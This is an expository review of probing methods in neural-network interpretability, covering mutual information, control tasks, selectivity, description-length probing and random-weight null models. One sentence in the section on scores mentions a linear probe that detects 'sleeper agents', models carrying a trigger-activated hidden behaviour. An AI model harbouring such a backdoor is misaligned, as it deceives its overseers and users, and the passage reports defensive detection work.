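# Probing whether a representation depends on its input, and when probe-based diagnostics can be trusted

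## What a probe measures and what it means for a representation to depend on its input

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of an input from the internal activations of a larger neural network. The property might be a word's part of speech, an object's position in a picture or the truth of a sentence. When the probe predicts well on examples outside its training set, researchers usually infer that the activations carry information about the property. When it predicts badly, they may infer that the information is missing, or that the network produces nearly the same activations for every input. The probe's performance alone doesn't justify either inference. A probe can memorise its task, or rely on a different property that correlates with the one of interest. It can also miss a signal because the signal is small in scale.

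*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the first studies of this kind to about 2015. Researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a single word. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio soon applied the idea to the intermediate layers of a network and called their classifiers "probes". They trained the probes independently of the network to measure how well a linear rule could recover task-relevant information at each layer (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

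### Encoders, probes and scores

An encoder is a network, or the part of one up to some layer, that turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers $z = f(x)$, called the representation. A language model computes a representation for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, usually with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

The simplest probe is linear. It gives each coordinate a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

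$$\hat{y} = g(Wz + b),$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ either leaves the result alone (when the property is a quantity) or turns it into probabilities (when the property is a category). A nonlinear probe puts one or more hidden layers between $z$ and the prediction. In either case the researcher runs the network over labelled inputs, saves the representations, and fits the probe while the encoder stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. The score comes from held-out examples that played no part in the fitting. Belinkov points out that this score depends on four things at once: the original model, the data behind it, the probe, and the probe's own dataset. Only the first two belong to the network under study.

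An auxiliary head is an output module that engineers add to a model. It can have exactly the same architecture as a probe, but its training differs because the corrections computed from its errors may also change the encoder.

Three scores are common in this literature. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and it means little without the base rate, since a probe that always gives the same answer reaches 95% when that answer is correct for 95% of the examples. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for a constant output and 1 for a perfect ranking. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for "sleeper agents" (models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that reached an AUROC above 0.99. For numerical properties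 the usual score is $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of the property, so always guessing the average gives zero.

How well a probe appears to work can depend on the score used. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) probed language models for properties of the programs they were writing. The probe for well-formed syntax had the lowest AUROC of all the probes but did well on the Brier score, which measures squared error in predicted probabilities. Nearly all the programs were well formed, so a near-constant prediction was close to the right answer for most of them.

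### Four questions

Let $X$ be an input drawn at random and $Z$ its representation. The standard measure of dependence between them is the mutual information,

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z).$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is, roughly, the number of bits it takes to identify the input, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the number it still takes after one has seen the representation. Mutual information is zero exactly when $X$ and $Z$ are independent. "The representation depends on its input" therefore has a plain formal meaning, $I(X;Z) > 0$. It is a weak claim, though, and people who use probes generally want to know one of four more specific things:

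1. Variation: does the representation change with the input by more than noise?
2. Decodability: can a stated kind of probe recover a named property from it?
3. Origin: did training put that property there?
4. Use: does the network rely on the property when it produces its output?

A high held-out score is direct evidence that a property can be decoded from the representation, which implies that the representation varies with that property. The score does not show whether training produced this decodability or whether the network uses the information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a wide enough network with random weights also permits accurate linear readout, which is why careful studies include such a network as a null model.

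In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) give an example of a quantity that a probe can decode but the classifier does not use. The representation is a pair $(M, N)$ of independent quantities, and the classifier outputs the sign of $N$. A probe can read $M$ off the first coordinate without error, yet changing $M$ never changes the output. Su and Zhang therefore say that a classifier uses $M$ if setting $M$ to different values changes the distribution of its predictions. Because this definition requires intervening on $M$, probing at fixed inputs cannot establish use.

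A representation can also change with an input that no probe can decode from it. Su and Zhang give the example of a standard normal variable $M$ represented by $M^2$, which determines the size of $M$ but not its sign. Any function of $M^2$ takes the same value for $M$ and $-M$, so its covariance with $M$ is zero, and no probe, however complex, predicts $M$ better than guessing its average.

A probe can also score low because the data contain too few independent samples to reveal a dependence. Su and Zhang audited a benchmark in which models infer a drone's intent from video, and tested whether the image representations carried the drone's radial velocity, its speed towards or away from the observer. The best correlation from any readout that combined several features was 0.08. But given the number of independent flight programs in the data, the test could reliably detect only correlations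 of about 0.6 or more, so it did not rule out a moderate dependence.

### Why a head on frozen activations cannot create dependence

Suppose a researcher suspects that an encoder has collapsed, trains a new module on its frozen output, and finds that the module's output varies with the input. A short argument shows that the module could not have restored the dependence on the input.

Let $T$ be the module's output for a new input $X$. The module sees only $Z$, and its weights were set without reference to this particular input. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information that $Z$ and $T$ jointly hold about $X$ in two ways:

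$$I(X; Z, T) = I(X;Z) + I(X;T \mid Z) = I(X;T) + I(X;Z \mid T).$$

Once $Z$ is known, $T$ has nothing further to do with $X$, so $I(X;T \mid Z) = 0$. Mutual information is never negative, so $I(X;Z \mid T) \ge 0$. It follows that

$$I(X;T) \le I(X;Z).$$

This is the data processing inequality. If $Z$ is the same vector for every input, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is also zero, however large the module is. The same argument holds with a property $Y$ in place of $X$.

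An apparent violation means that some premise failed or that the score did not measure what the researcher thought it did. The module may have had another path to the input or the labels, such as a connection that skips the encoder or the position of an example in a file sorted by class.

If training updated the encoder, the $Z$ being examined is no longer the original one, and the difference can be large. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained the image model SimCLR with and without a projector, a small module between the representation and the training loss. The representation lost some of its directions of variation without the projector but kept them with it.

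Overfitting breaks the premise that a probe's weights don't depend on the examples used to evaluate it. The weights are fitted to the training inputs and labels, so the probe's output on those examples can match the labels even if $Z$ is useless for predicting labels on other examples. The premise holds again on held-out data, as long as nobody has used that data to tune the probe. Control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, measure how much a probe can learn by fitting its training examples in this way.

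With a confound, by contrast, the inequality holds and only the interpretation is wrong. Bau Lab's teaching page *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* gives the hypothetical example of a probe for whether a sentence mentions France, fitted to examples most of which also mention Paris. The representation does vary with the input, but the probe may be detecting mentions of Paris instead of France.

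### From information to usable information

Many networks have representations that trivially vary with the input, because their encoders are one-to-one, meaning they never send two different inputs to the same vector. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the input exactly, so $H(X \mid Z) = 0$ and the mutual information takes its largest possible value, $H(X)$.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that common decoder-only language models are one-to-one in this sense. With randomly drawn starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps, the probability that two different prompts share a final-token representation is zero. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no identical representations in any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart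 at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. Their inversion algorithm tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the resulting vector matches, and it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error. They leave open whether the theorem extends to vision transformers.

So a language model cannot, in the strict sense, lose its dependence on the prompt. But in this sense, a difference in the tenth decimal place counts as much as any other. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is infinite for continuous inputs. For a finite dataset, it equals the entropy of the dataset for practically any weights. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits at every layer,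 before and after training. Earlier researchers had plotted this quantity rising and falling over training, but those changes were an artefact of sorting activations into bins and reflected how tightly the representations clustered.

Their remedy was to add random noise to every neuron, so that differences well below the noise level stop counting. Because the noise level is a choice, a claim that a representation varies "beyond noise" is definite only if it states the level. The choice is limited by how much noise the network can take before it makes more errors. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1 left validation errors at about 50, the same as with no noise. Errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5.

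There is also the matter of who does the decoding. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took mutual information as the proper target of probing and followed the idea to its end. A probe's average error in log-probability, $H_q(Y \mid Z)$, is never less than the true conditional entropy, so

$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid Z),$$

and the strongest available probe gives the tightest bound. But if the language model BERT is one-to-one, its representations hold exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the raw sentence does. They concluded that probing for such properties may, in a sense, not be well grounded at all, and that the field needed a formal account of how easily a property can be extracted.

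A thought experiment in Hewitt's blog post *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* illustrates the problem with mutual information. One box receives a hard logic puzzle and prints a solution in a code of two nonsense words. Another prints a unique serial number for each puzzle. The first box has done nearly all the work of solving the puzzle and the second has done none, but both outputs have the same mutual information with the answer, since someone with unlimited computing power could work out the answer from either.

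Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied the missing definition. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, each of which assigns probabilities to the values of $Y$ and is free to ignore its input. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$ be the lowest expected log-loss that any member of the family achieves when it sees $Z$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ the lowest without seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

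$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to $R^2$ times the variance of $Y$. A probe score estimates usable information for one family, so it can differ between families even when the vectors are the same.

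Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but decryption makes the plans far easier to predict. This is consistent with the proof above, because processing a frozen representation cannot create dependence, but it can make an existing dependence accessible to a weak probe. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a dependence is new or has only become accessible.

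### Collapse and calibration

A representation collapses when it loses its dependence on the input. In complete collapse, every input receives the same vector. In dimensional collapse, the vectors still differ, but only along a few directions. Jing and colleagues found dimensional collapse in SimCLR by computing the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Several of the matrix's singular values, which measure the spread along separate directions, had dropped to practically zero. Checking coordinates one at a time can miss dimensional collapse because, as *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) points out, every coordinate can have high variance while all of them move together, as in a vector made of 128 copies of one number. In conditional collapse, all inputs in a category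 receive the same vector. Goldfeld and colleagues observed a partial form of this, in which the vectors for inputs of the same class drew closer together over training.

A common quick check is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Values close to 1 across unrelated inputs can come from collapse or equally from a large constant component that every vector shares.

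Calibration steps alter the vectors before or after probing. Centring subtracts the average vector. Standardisation also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, giving it mean zero and variance one. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. Realignment maps one set of representations onto another, for instance by a rotation. Some of these steps can also counter collapse during training. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) prevents complete collapse by standardising each batch and reduces dimensional collapse by whitening it. The averages and variances should be computed from the training examples alone, as in the whitening step of Kutluozen and colleagues. Otherwise the transformation depends partly on the held-out examples used to test the probe.

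### A signal that rescaling reveals, and one that it cannot

A two-coordinate example shows how far these steps can move a score. Let the label $s$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the representation be

$$h = (10,\; 0.01s).$$

The cosine similarity between the two classes is $(100 - 0.0001)/(100 + 0.0001)$, about 0.999998. By that measure the encoder has collapsed.

Now fit a linear probe by ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on large weights, here 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, with the constant term free of charge. The first coordinate never changes, so its weight is zero. The second has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.01 with the label, which gives it a weight of

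$$w = \frac{0.01}{0.0001 + 0.01} \approx 0.99.$$

The probe predicts $0.0099s$, and its $R^2$ is $1 - (1 - 0.0099)^2$, or about 0.02. The prediction still has the right sign every time, so accuracy and AUROC are perfect. The probe has found the signal, but the penalty keeps its weight too small to fit the target. A perfect fit needs a weight of 100, which would add a penalty of 100 to remove a squared error of 1. When they train networks, Kutluozen and colleagues also rely on the fact that reading a quantity off a low-variance direction takes large weights, which a penalty on the readout discourages.

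Standardisation turns the second coordinate into $s$ and the first into zero. The ridge weight is then $1/1.01$, again about 0.99, but the prediction is now $0.99s$ and $R^2$ is about 0.9999. Centring alone takes the cosine similarity between the classes from 0.999998 to −1. The representation held one full bit of information about the label before and after standardisation, but standardisation increased the information usable by a linear probe with a limit on its weights. An unpenalised linear probe would have had an $R^2$ of 1 both times, so a report of a probe's $R^2$ needs to include the penalty. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularisation first among the settings to which probes are sensitive, ahead of the optimiser, early stopping, the handling of unbalanced classes and the data split.

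Next, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the second coordinate. Its variance becomes $0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101$, of which the label accounts for 0.0001. The best $R^2$ that any linear probe can reach is

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0101} \approx 0.01.$$

Standardisation does not change this ceiling, because it divides signal and noise by the same number. The ridge probe's score rises from about 0.007 to 0.0099, and it predicts the correct sign 54% of the time. A nonlinear probe gains essentially nothing, because the best possible prediction from the second coordinate is its hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly linear at values this small. The mutual information with the label has fallen from one bit to about 0.007.

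After standardisation, however, the noisy representation looks as varied as the clean one. Its second coordinate has unit variance, and any two centred vectors have a cosine similarity of either 1 or −1. The difference is visible only when the labels are used, because the centred vectors of two inputs from the same class now point the same way just 50.3% of the time. If the noise is random interference inside the network, the representation hardly depends on its input at all, but if the noise comes from other features of the input, the representation still varies a great deal with the input and only its information about $s$ is almost gone.

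## Part-of-speech probes that memorise words

Most English words have a usual part of speech. "The" is almost always a determiner, though some words, like "record" and "love", can be nouns or verbs depending on the sentence. A probe that can identify which word a vector came from could therefore tag text quite well by memorising each word's usual tag, even if the network had never sorted words into grammatical categories. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much common probes can memorise in this way.

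They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo builds a vector for each word from its characters, then passes the vectors through two recurrent layers, which add information from the surrounding sentence. Transformers soon replaced models like ELMo, so the scores below are dated, but researchers still use the experimental design.

### A fixed random tag for every word

The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the Penn Treebank, an annotated English corpus with 39,832 training sentences. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary (word type) and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. They drew from the distribution of the real tags, so the two tasks had similar label frequencies. In their illustration, "the" and "ran" both get tag 10 and "cat" gets tag 37 in every sentence.

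ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because they are arbitrary. A probe can learn them, but only by recognising the word from its vector and recalling the tag. Even a perfect memoriser has to guess for words that are missing from the training data. Selectivity is the gap between the two tasks:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, were:

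| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | default (1,000 units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | default (1,000 units) | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers | dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
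| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

With default settings, the linear and multilayer probes were almost equally accurate on real tags but differed by 22 points on random ones. Dropout, which zeroes random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it made the multilayer probes slightly less selective. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layers to 10 units greatly increased selectivity while barely reducing accuracy. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also increase selectivity, but only at particular settings.

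Ordinary regularisation is a poor remedy for this memorisation because it is meant to close the gap between training and test accuracy. A probe that has memorised a tag for "cat" will also tag every "cat" in the test sentences correctly, so there may be little gap to close.

Hewitt and Liang also probed for dependency edges, which means finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. In the control version, each word type is randomly assigned to attach always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real edges and 93.0% on the random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. But it beat the simpler bilinear probe by 3.3 points on the real edges, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax.

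ELMo's control accuracy of 92.8% on held-out sentences is strong evidence that its vectors identify the words they came from, and therefore depend on the input. It is unclear whether the probe extracts part of speech from the vectors or infers it from word identity. An encoder that had collapsed completely would also have a selectivity near zero, since both probes could only predict the most common tag. Selectivity is therefore hard to interpret unless the two accuracies are reported with it.

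### ELMo's two layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower there, at 26.0 against 31.4. They suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that this could explain the small advantage in accuracy.

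They also ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.1% accuracy on that network's output and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the second layer, so the probe on the second layer had less scope to rely on word identity. Accuracy alone would have missed this effect of training.

These gaps come almost entirely from the control task. They show that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, but not that a probe on the first layer used word identity to predict the real tags. The paper's accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, claims only that the result reopens the question of which layer represents part of speech better.

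### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues favour the strongest available probe because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. They rejected the premise that a good probe should be bad at memorising, pointing out that remembering words is a large part of knowing a language. They also objected that the control task removes ambiguity. It gives "love" the same tag every time, although the word can be a noun or a verb. No method can solve such a task better than a lookup table with no learned parameters.

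Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often tagged singular proper names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. They suspected that it was combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" in a way that did not reflect ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the multilayer probe made fewer errors overall, so a weaker probe is more likely to mislead.

In place of a control task they proposed a control function $c$, which degrades the representation and leaves the labels alone. Their choice of $c$ replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word type, so all information about the sentence disappears. The gain is the information about the property that is lost:

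$$G = I(Y;Z) - I(Y;c(Z)) = H(Y \mid c(Z)) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

The true gain cannot be negative, by the data processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues estimated it for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using fastText word vectors as the control and picking the best of 50 probes for each estimate. For part of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five languages. It was 0.16 bits in English, about 4% of the uncertainty in the tags, and 0.27 bits in Korean, but −0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative estimates to limited training data, which left the probes further from optimal on BERT than on fastText. For dependency labels, which rely more on context, every estimated gain was positive, and the largest was 12%, in English.

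Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem with their method. A perfect probe could recover the whole sentence from BERT's vector, so the gain would equal the information that the sentence gives about a word's tag beyond what the word itself gives. That quantity is a property of the language, so it would be the same for any one-to-one encoder. The estimates differ between encoders only because real probes are imperfect.

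### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, introduced a measure of how easily a probe can extract a property. Suppose Alice has the representations and their tags, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a trained probe, the message length would be the probe's log-loss, $-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid z_i)$. Bob has no probe, however, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey one, directly or indirectly.

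In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible tags. She and Bob then train identical probes on what she has sent, use them to encode the next block, retrain on the larger set, and carry on until all the tags have gone across. With blocks ending at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

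A property that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short code. Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it takes more bits to specify the weights more precisely. Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units that had shown low selectivity.

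| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random (kilobits) | Variational code, real / random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on the real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, which the word vector supplies, while some real tags depend on context that layer 0 does not have. The code for the real tags is still much shorter, presumably because words with the same tag have something in common, while random tags have to be learned word by word. Voita and Titov also report that code length stayed stable over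 ten probe settings, while accuracy did not.

But description length does not settle the dispute about ELMo's layers. The real tags have a shorter code at layer 1, which agrees with accuracy. The ratio of the random tags' code length to the real tags' code length is larger at layer 2 (6.2 against 5.4 for the online code), which agrees with selectivity. A short code also does not rule out a confound, since a confound that is easy to learn gives a short code too. Belinkov notes that the measure still depends on the probe and both datasets, so lengths from different set-ups are not comparable.

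### Whether the criteria agree

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile selectivity with the gain. They split a probe's log-loss into three terms:

$$H_q(Y \mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Y;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true conditional probabilities $p$. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, so on this account Hewitt and Liang's distinction is sound. Subtracting the loss on the real task from the loss on a control task leaves $I(Y;Z)$ plus a constant plus an error, which is the difference between the two tasks' divergences. Control functions leave an error of the same form. If the two divergences are equal, both methods track the information in the representation.

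The derivation requires control labels that are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are not, because each word keeps the same tag once it is drawn, and a multilayer probe recovers more than 90% of the tags from ELMo's vectors. Labels shuffled separately for every token fit the derivation much better.

The experimental results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Over more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion correlate no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. These correlations are low by ordinary standards, and a researcher choosing one probe out of thousands could easily choose a different one under each criterion. Both criteria did lead to similar rules of thumb,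 such as using small probes and a little weight decay.

### What a representation adds to the word

If the worry is word identity, a researcher can also hand it to the probe outright. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline $B$, such as a context-free word vector, and another on $B$ together with the representation. The difference in performance estimates the conditional usable information, which is the lowest expected log-loss that the permitted probes can reach from $B$ alone, minus the lowest they can reach from $B$ and the representation together.

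The older practice was to probe the baseline $B$ and the representation $Z$ separately, then subtract the baseline's accuracy from the representation's. Hewitt gives a made-up example in which this goes wrong. The representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one, and is a zero vector otherwise. On a four-word sentence, a probe on the baseline gets 75% of the tags right and a probe on the representation gets 25%, a difference of −50 points. A probe given both gets every tag right, so the conditional score is +25 points.

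With unlimited probes, the two procedures would give the same result whenever the baseline is a function of the representation, and Pimentel and colleagues prove that their gain is a conditional mutual information. With limited probes, the results can differ. The probe that sees both inputs can ignore $Z$, so apart from estimation error its score cannot fall below the baseline's. This guards against results like the one for Turkish.

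Conditional probing controls only for the baseline the researcher chooses. The conditional score also rises if a layer adds no new information but re-encodes word identity so that a linear probe can use it more easily, because usable information depends on what the probe can extract.

### Controls in recent work

Selectivity is still in use. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed twelve properties through the training of two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They defined decodability as selectivity, using a control task that gives each word type a random label, as Hewitt and Liang did. They also measured how closely each probe's directions aligned with the directions to which the model's training loss is most sensitive. Training part-of-speech probes on a fraction of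 the data inflated the peak alignment to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its full-data value. After they subtracted the alignment of a control probe, the peak was 0.98 to 1.14 times its full-data value.

For seven of the properties, including part of speech, the training and test sets share words, so a control probe can still score well by memorising. The other five are statistics of n-grams (single tokens, pairs and triples), such as the log-probability of a token given the one before it. For these, Wang and colleagues split the data so that no n-gram appears in both the training and test sets, and draw the control values separately for each set. Memorising the training values therefore doesn't help a control probe on the test set.

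The split does not stop a probe from memorising individual tokens. Every token in a test pair also occurs in the training pairs, so a probe could learn how common each token is and use that to predict much of a pair's log-probability. Wang and colleagues therefore also probe for pointwise mutual information, which is the log-probability minus the lower-order term. In the larger model, this change of target lowered the best $R^2$ from 0.82 to 0.63 for pairs and from 0.76 to 0.18 for triples. Most of the apparent success on triples seems to have come from simpler statistics.

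Other recent papers shuffle or resample the labels example by example. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, probed BERT and Llama models for word meaning and ran control tasks with randomly sampled labels. For probes predicting whether a sentence's subject is animate, control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.53, while real accuracy was as high as 1.00. They concluded that the probes were highly selective.

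If every token instead gets its own random label, the training set doesn't help predict the test labels, because words no longer have fixed labels that a memorising probe can exploit. Every probe scores near chance, however large it is and however much it memorises. Suppose that the most common part-of-speech tag covers 15% of tokens. Control accuracy on held-out text would then be at most about 15%, and the "selectivity" of Hewitt and Liang's default probes would be 82.2 for the linear one and 82.3 for the one with a hidden layer. With fixed random tags, the selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5.

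Shuffled labels are still useful for checking whether a score beats chance. Feng and colleagues also tested whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For one Llama model, a probe on the difference between the two word vectors scored 0.568 with real labels and 0.561 with random ones, a gap of two pairs out of 280.

Their other check better shows how much the word alone explains. They fed the models single words instead of sentences, and the probe still identified animate subjects from the noun's own vector with an accuracy of 1.00. When the probe predicted whether a verb describes an action with a natural endpoint, its accuracy on BERT was 0.83 with the sentence, 0.75 with the verb alone and 0.52 with random labels.

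## Networks with random weights that pass the test

Whereas a control task keeps the network and makes the labels arbitrary, the reverse experiment keeps the labels and replaces the network with an untrained one with random weights. The best-known precedent is a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and as a result it found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

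*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model and averaged the token representations of each sentence. Some principal components of these averages correlated with the reviewer's verdict at p < 0.05. These correlations are weak and no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. But a simple probe on the same averages also predicted the verdict better than chance on held-out sentences. It could do so because a random network still gives each word its own fixed vector, so the average retains information about which words the sentence contains, and words like "terrible" help predict the verdict.

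### Testing a network against its randomised copies

The paper's proposal is to run the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network and see where the real one ranks. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the trained network's score, here the probe's held-out accuracy or $R^2$, and let $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$ be the scores of probes trained in the same way on $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

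$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If training made no difference, the trained network would be another draw from the same distribution, and every rank would be equally likely. Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network among the draws, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold for any $B$. The number of copies only sets the smallest possible p-value, which is about 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

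The experimenters used 100 copies for each of three tasks.

For sentiment, they fitted linear probes to every layer of BERT on 1,000 sentences. All the trained layers beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at least five of the hundred random networks did as well as the trained one. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers, so training may have had an effect that the test failed to detect.

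For part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences, accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers beat the copies of BERT with random weights, and by much less than they beat a probe that always gives the most common tag.

The third task was geography. Earlier work had found that a linear probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's representation of its name, and some took this as a sign that the model contains a map of the world. The experimenters repeated this with the small model Pythia-160M, but this time they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and the last randomised layer still gave about 0.38. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations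 of the null. That number is large because the random copies barely differ from one another, and it doesn't mean that the trained blocks added much geographic information.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds that place coordinates can also be partly recovered from context-free word vectors, which contain nothing like a map. Names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places lie closer to words like "ucla" and "purdue". Closeness to many individual words correlates with a coordinate, at up to 0.45, though none of these words is itself a coordinate.

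### What each null asks

Randomising everything is one option among several, and the result depends on what the null model keeps.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The whole network | Does the score beat chance? |
| All weights random | The architecture | Did training make any difference? |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | The architecture and the word vectors | Did the layers add to what the embeddings held? |
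| Random rotation of a layer | All distances and angles between vectors | Does the finding depend on individual coordinates? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Did the property appear later in training? |

The rotation null is useless for an ordinary linear probe because rotating the representations rotates the best weights with them and leaves the score unchanged, even with a ridge penalty. The rotation null is suited to claims about single neurons.

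A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks what probes can decode from Pythia models during training. With shuffled labels, probes for number comparisons scored below 0.56, so that test revealed no problem. But with real labels, a probe on the checkpoint from before training scored 0.86 to 0.89. The same numbers appeared in training and test pairs, so a probe could score well by learning a value for each number from its token.

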